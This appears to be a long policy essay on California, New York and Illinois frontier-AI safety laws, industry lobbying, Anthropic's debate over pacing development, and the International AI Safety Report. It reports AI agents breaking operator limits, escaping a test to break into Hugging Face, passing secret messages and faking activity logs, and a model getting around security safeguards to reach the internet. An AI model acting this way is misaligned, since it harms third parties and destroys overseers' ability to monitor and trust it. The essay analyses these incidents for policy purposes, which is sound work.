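California forbids developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The final law protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on an older law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of danger.

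### Reporting an accident in three states

Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large developer uses an AI agent to run equipment in a research laboratory. The underlying model is above the compute threshold and operates in all three states. The agent gets around the limits its operators set, overheats a vessel and burns two technicians. The company learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March.

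The company must report the accident because a loss of control that injures someone is a "critical safety incident". All three laws define this term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The other three kinds are harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and certain forms of deception by a model.

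| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March |
| Illinois | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 21 March |

Particle News is the source for the Illinois recipients and deadline. In New York, the 72 hours start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. If the agent were still running and might injure someone else, California and New York would also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Illinois also requires the company to notify law enforcement when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

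Incident reports to California and New York can be short. They must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company does not have to explain how it detected the problem or whether there had been earlier warnings. Both states also exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so residents might learn of an incident only from the press or an anonymised annual report.

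Under SB 53, a company whose AI agent breaks into another company's systems probably does not have to report it if nobody is injured. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

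Arnold and Llerena had reached much the same conclusion in July. The attack had caused no injuries and limited financial damage, so the only category that might apply was deception. That category requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The episode must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. They also found it illogical to require proof of danger before a company has to report, since one purpose of reporting is to find out how dangerous an incident was.

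Evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages. Mission Local also describes them faking parts of their activity logs. But a company could still argue that stealing the answers to a test does not show a greater risk of mass death. The state's emergency office defended the law, saying it was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That defense is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but much less so when the company's own models carried out the attack.

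### How the bills passed

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI developers. He dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its requirement that companies be able to shut models down, and its yearly audits. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes each year.

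Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In his signing statement, he recommended the law as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

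New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill that June, the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Its original text would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

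Governor Kathy Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry had also lobbied her, Ha reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to make her changes the following year. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

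The amendment replaced most of the bill with California's text. It removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also replaced a training-cost test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As a result, a well-funded start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and avoid the heavier duties until its revenue passes the threshold.

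Another deletion attracted less attention. According to Mondaq, the original bill would have required companies to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in the final law, although a company could still have disputed whether the attack pointed to critical harm. New York kept its 72-hour deadline but narrowed the events it covers.

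OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but asked for federal legislation. They also supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source models. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House passed it 110–0 in May 2026, according to NBC News figures cited by anintent (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law was not a reaction to the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed ten days later.

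OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but less than a year later it supported a law that imposed much the same duties and added audits. The company may have come to see the risk differently, or it may have preferred similar laws in several states to a mixture of different ones. Its support would be stronger evidence of concern if it had accepted a ban on dangerous releases. The large majorities in Illinois are also limited evidence of concern, because few legislators had to go against the industry's leading companies to vote for the bill.

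The Illinois votes show that members of both parties were willing to pass rules written explicitly for catastrophic risk. In California, both of the law's sponsors were Democrats, and Wiener, who wrote it, had also written SB 1047. His persistence is good evidence of his own conviction but little evidence that others had come to share it. The spread of such legislation to New York and Illinois is better evidence that concern was growing.

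### Whether the laws bind companies

California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks. Much of the law requires those companies to continue what they were already doing. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments to break.

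The rules on internal risk have a similar flaw. A company must send California a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warned that such rules could encourage companies to assess less often or less rigorously. In July the Future of Life Institute warned that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a change to its framework, but cannot stop the change. In May, Gounardes introduced *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) in the New York State Senate to set minimum standards for frameworks, which would address part of this problem.

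The laws nevertheless changed the consequences for companies that break their promises. Before 2026, a developer that abandoned a voluntary commitment suffered mainly embarrassment. A large developer in California now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or misleads the public about following it. An attorney general can use the framework as evidence without having to prove that the company should have adopted it.

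The fines alone are too small to make developers comply. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the largest developers. SB 1047's maximum would have risen with the cost of the model. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose documents and explain itself in court, which may worry executives more than the fine.

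Detecting violations is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The narrow definition of a protected employee makes whistleblower tips less likely. Illinois's audits should help from 2028, because an outsider will check whether companies do what they have promised. But confirming that a company has followed a weak framework does not show that its models are safe.

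*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives the best defence of this approach. Governments have little evidence about AI risk. If they wait for more, they may act too late, but strict rules adopted early may be the wrong ones. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a good argument for starting with transparency, but it depends on companies reporting the incidents from which governments most need to learn. The state learned about one such incident, the Hugging Face attack, because the companies chose to disclose it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

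New York and Illinois quickly copied California's template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that almost every major developer in the world has users in at least one of the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the laws had in effect created a national standard. One drawback of the copying is that New York and Illinois also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident.

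### Compliance in the first year

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as high-risk for cybersecurity but maintained that its framework did not require the safeguards critics expected. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) presented this as a possible violation of SB 53. A blog's allegation is not proof that OpenAI broke the law, but the dispute shows that compliance depends heavily on how a company words its own framework.

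Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Confidential reports make compliance hard for outsiders to judge. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on older and broader laws, and SB 53 does not appear to have led to any penalties so far.

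Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his own bill, would have covered the attack. Whether it would have depends partly on how much compute OpenAI used to train the models, which is not public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made the more modest claim that the vetoed bill would have required audits and precautions. Outside researchers were able to investigate the attack only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed to limit their work to 18 days of activity and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

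In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal covered conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matched what OpenAI's agents had already done. It would fill a gap, but it is narrower than a duty to report every serious loss of control.

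### The 10^26 threshold

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that threshold. The legislature expected those models to be the most dangerous.

Anthropic weakened that assumption on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models stay below the threshold even when the state counts later training. A commenter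 there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

SB 53 can apply to a company without covering most of its products. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, and it must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The company need not publish a risk summary for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, however capable the model is. SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models but does not require them to.

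Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute its competitors use, so his explanation is uncertain. The narrow definition of an incident could have excluded the attack even if OpenAI's models were far above the threshold.

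McCandlish said that Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 had recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic's willingness to accept that burden makes its proposal somewhat more credible. The burden is modest, however, because Anthropic already publishes risk assessments, and a lower threshold would also impose duties on competitors that publish less.

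A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and less than 4 × 10^24 in 2028, so it would fall below even the new threshold within three years. Legislators could instead base the rules on what a model can do, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rules apply to it. Compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

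Kaplan's article examines another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It can help researchers forecast a model's abilities, but it does not reflect what the model learns later through reinforcement learning. Replacing the compute threshold with a loss threshold would therefore leave out an important part of training. A law that combined compute, revenue and tested abilities would be less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it would be more complicated.

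In 2025, California legislators removed the attorney general's power to widen the law's coverage. Attorney General Bonta might otherwise have used that power to respond to Anthropic's disclosure, but now only the legislature can make that change. He has already joined a state senator in proposing a new bill that goes well beyond transparency. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would impose "speed limits" on AI development.

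## What AI company leaders warned of and what they lobbied for

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025, then supported a stricter law in Illinois within a year. Throughout that period, it told the public that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Leaders of rival companies gave similar warnings, while some of their lobbyists opposed rules that those warnings might have led to.

### Six companies in 2025

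| Company | A warning from 2025 | What it wanted from lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In November it called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic | No government approval before release, no SB 53, and federal control of AI rules |
| Anthropic | In September Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent | No moratorium; it endorsed SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind | In June Demis Hassabis said misuse of AI worried him more than job losses | Google wanted federal control of AI rules |
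| Microsoft | In November its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, ruled out building superintelligence that people could not control | Its lobbyists supported the moratorium |
| Meta | In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns | Its lobbyists supported the moratorium, and it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code |
| xAI | In February Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20 percent | It accepted only the safety chapter of the EU code |

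Insurance Journal reported after the Senate vote that Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. The Financial Times had reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Meta also set up a super PAC in California and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured AI, according to Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC*.

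A company's position on a particular bill is a better guide to its politics than the strength of its leader's warnings or the size of its lobbying budget. Musk and Amodei gave similar odds of disaster, but xAI did not join Anthropic in endorsing SB 53. Lobbying budgets are a poor guide as well, because companies disclose a quarterly total for federal lobbying without dividing it by subject, and Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition law.

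### Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman changed his position more than any other leader. On 16 May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most capable models and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety rules. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would badly damage American leadership in AI. Two months earlier OpenAI had asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government.

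An agency that can withdraw a developer's licence can usually stop a release, so licensing developers differs little in practice from approving each product, although Altman could answer that the two are different. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it. Requiring government approval before release is the most direct way for a government to enforce that principle, and Altman had opposed it in May.

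Amodei was more consistent. He argued against the moratorium in The New York Times on 5 June 2025 and asked instead for a federal law requiring large developers to publish how they test for serious risks. He was willing to let such a law replace state laws on the same subject. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it still said federal rules would be better.

Critics saw regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks publicly accused Anthropic's leaders of this and warned that they might end up suppressing cheaper open-source models, according to 杨 in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*. SB 53 is a weak example of capture because its revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the main duties. But Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so the law required little new from it, and its endorsement of the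 law is only modest evidence of conviction.

Amodei's later positions are better evidence against the charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which he argued that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes. A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for that protection. He had also hardened his view on preemption, and now wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. But he also backed three bills meant to restrain China's AI development, and those would help Anthropic's business as well as American security.

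### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future was the AI industry's most direct attempt to keep legislators from regulating it. It launched on 25 August 2025 to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI", according to a press release quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Its founding donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

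The organisers planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before moving on to the congressional midterms. They copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry had used to support friendly candidates of both parties. Such spending is partly meant as a deterrent, because legislators may decide not to write an unwelcome bill if a super PAC has ended the career of someone who did.

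Backers had pledged more than $100 million, but the group and its affiliates had raised only $50.8 million by the end of the year. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave almost half of that, $12.5 million each. The figures are from Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

The group's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million opposing him, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The campaign also did little to deter legislators in Illinois, one of the four states where the group had planned to begin. The state's House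 passed its frontier AI bill with no votes against.

By then the group was losing donors. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Conway's spokesman, Jay Carney, said Conway regretted giving money. Hashim and Irwin report that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require a kill switch for AI.

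Rival groups had formed to support candidates who wanted safety rules. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backed, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress. Some of the rival groups' money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This put some OpenAI employees on the opposite side from the company's president, so it is misleading to speak of a single company view.

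Shakeel Hashim concluded that voters wanted regulation so strongly that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". This goes too far, because the opponent Leading the Future spent the most to defeat did lose. Hashim was also close to the story, since his reporting had helped to provoke the OpenAI staff. The spending he listed for the three safety groups is only part of what they spent, and it totals $8.2 million, the same as Leading the Future spent on Bores alone. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank. The evidence better supports the conclusion that its donors were embarrassed to be associated with it after the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, and that its original demand, preemption with no federal standard in return, had become very hard to defend.

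### Four explanations

Hypocrisy is the simplest explanation for a leader who warns of catastrophe but opposes rules to prevent it. If leaders do not believe their warnings, or do not care enough to make sacrifices over them, one would expect them to warn often, resist any rule that would constrain them, and drop promises that become burdensome. Funding a campaign against a legislator who wrote a safety bill would also fit this explanation.

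Sincere people could behave in some of the same ways because of a collective-action problem. Each company might want everyone to slow down but expect to lose customers and influence if it slowed alone. It would then weaken its own promises while asking governments to bind all its competitors.

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. The revised policy it published on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective-action problem as the company's main justification. If one developer paused alone, the policy said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the same year, Anthropic's *Policy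 on the AI Exponential* called for laws requiring all frontier developers to produce regular risk reports and undergo independent evaluation, which is more than California or New York required.

The same explanation does not fit Altman's 2025 testimony well. Requiring federal approval before release would have bound OpenAI's American competitors too, which would have solved much of the problem. It would not have bound Chinese developers, so his opposition makes more sense if he had those rivals in mind. But a company can cite fear of China to excuse almost any refusal, including one that has nothing to do with China.

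Companies may also sincerely prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. A company with that preference would oppose state bills, support a demanding federal law, and reject any preemption that leaves nothing in place of the state laws. Several big companies did not meet the last condition in 2025, when they supported a moratorium on state laws that came with no federal standard. Amodei opposed the moratorium. OpenAI's behaviour improved in 2026, when it asked for federal legislation and backed the Illinois law in the meantime.

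Finally, the warnings may be marketing. An executive who says that a product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily capable. The blogger Rod Trent argued this in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), writing that Anthropic already had a marketing department, "called 'existential risk.'" If this is right, the warnings should cluster around fundraising and product launches, and should not harm the interests of those who make them.

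Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of the same person. They lead to different predictions mainly when a warning starts to work against the interests of whoever gave it, as some did in the second half of 2026.

### Pacing the frontier while selling shares

In early June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. A few days later its policy head, Marina Favaro, and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help. On the same day Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a Bloomberg conference that training was extremely capital-intensive and that public markets suited such a business, as 杨 reported.

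The pause that Favaro and Clark had in mind depended on the other leading companies joining and on a way to verify that they had slowed. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The timing is consistent with marketing, but a company that expected to need everyone's cooperation would have set the same conditions.

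The argument became public news in September. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 9 September that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Resigning from a company about to sell shares is much stronger evidence of concern than signing a letter, because it costs more. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

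Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

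His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not slow progress.

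Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours, according to Trent, though agreeing required nothing of them at the time. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models that month, but only after an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman called a stock-market listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic kept working toward one, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. The talk of slowing down unsettled some of both companies' start-up customers, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, which weakens the theory that it was good advertising.

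On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the center's warning about extinction in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

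*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and a Fields medallist. Their motives differed. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wants to stop the race to superintelligence, whereas Guillaume Verdon is known for wanting to speed AI up. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. The Future of Life Institute published a separate condemnation on the same day. On the 19th, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the company completed the largest IPO on record, raising $81 billion.

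### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to align the model better with what people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

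This was the first time in the dispute that Anthropic had slowed its own work without an incident forcing it to. Amodei described six weeks as substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The slowdown is also evidence against the strongest version of the collective-action argument, which Anthropic had used in February, since the company evidently now thought it could slow a little on its own without falling too far behind.

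But the sacrifice was small by Anthropic's own standards. Amodei wanted the law to require a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, a company improving its models twice as fast as before would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks.

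Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, which shows that investors did not punish the decision. The rise seems to support the marketing explanation, although weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption may have contributed to it. The timing is evidence against that explanation. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, whereas a company using caution to attract buyers would presumably have announced it beforehand, when it could have raised the price.

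Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This returned him close to his 2023 position. The change was even larger for Brockman, who had helped to found a super PAC against strict AI laws fifteen months earlier. Both men had good reason to reconsider after their own company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they also faced lawsuits from several states and a backlash among their staff, so it is hard to know how much of the change reflected their beliefs.

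### Whether Anthropic should stop first

Many of Anthropic's critics thought that a company which warned of losing control of self-improving AI should stop trying to build it, whatever its competitors did. Amodei (2026) disagreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed careful developers could make the risks very small. He also defended what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy a successful company's good safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers.

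Amodei conceded that although this strategy gives a company more influence over its competitors when it leads them, its lead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he acknowledged that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Zvi Mowshowitz centred his criticism on this point, arguing that if Anthropic could get its competitors to improve their safety practices from second place, or from a tie for first, much of the case for staying ahead disappears. He also thought that the safety practices at the "top" were still far from adequate, so competitors who copied them would not be safe either.

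The disagreement depends on what Anthropic's competitors would do if it fell behind. If they would carry on at the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing alone, and the world would gain little time. If they are moving fast partly because Anthropic is, a pause would slow them too. Events on 30 November slightly support the critics' view, since OpenAI published its own proposal for limits within hours of Anthropic's announcement, though it did not announce a matching delay.

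Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Keeping that promise would be far better evidence of his sincerity than the first six weeks of delay, particularly if a competitor had released a stronger model by then.

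## The International AI Safety Report and its official backing

Governments need a way to check the warnings that companies like Anthropic give about their own technology, and the International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt to provide one. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and continued after political priorities shifted toward competition. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the second followed in February 2026 without the backing of the United States.

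### How the report works

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared review of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, received an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Ninety-six experts then contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

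*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the report is written. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior academics, AI companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report. Under the rules in the UK government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should explain where experts disagree and why, and may record dissenting views if the disagreement persists.

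The UK government took inspiration for these rules from bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but none can veto a sentence in the AI report. This protects the writers' independence, but it also means that governments have not committed themselves to the report's contents.

Bengio and his colleagues review evidence but recommend no policies. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting too early and acting too late, which Ziosi and colleagues also raised in defending SB 53. Avoiding policy recommendations probably made it easier for China and the United States to nominate members to the same panel, but it also allows ministers to accept every finding without acting on any of them.

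Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement and later public appeals, so a sceptical government could suspect the report of bias. The range of views among its advisers is some protection against that. The advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology.

Britain still provides much of the report's staff. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as it did before its name changed. Peter Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" proved correct at least in this respect.

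### From yearly report to running updates

The first edition was finished on 5 December 2024 and was out of date before it was published. Later that December, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had thought was out of reach.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first of two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explaining that a yearly publication could not keep up with AI development. The first update covered what the models could do. Over the previous year, the length of software and reasoning tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours of human work.

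The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards. Developers were getting better at training models to resist malicious instructions, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12. The update also cited a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

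The second full edition has a narrower scope than the first. Bengio and his colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, though they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. A larger share of the report therefore covered catastrophic risk, at a time when many politicians were becoming less focused on the subject.

### Three findings that changed

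In January 2025 Bengio reported that AI systems had shown some ability to give instructions for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. In new experiments, one system's plans for producing a biological weapon were sometimes better than those of experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium.

By the autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The October update also cited a study in which an AI model beat 94 percent of the virologists tested at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The second edition added a trial comparing people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. The model, running without its usual safeguards, helped substantially with tasks that stood in for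 acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

The trial improves on tests of what a model knows because it measures what people can do with the model's help. But it came from Anthropic's own documents, and researchers cannot test the real task without risking a breach of weapons treaties. Experts still disagree about how far the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would stop a novice.

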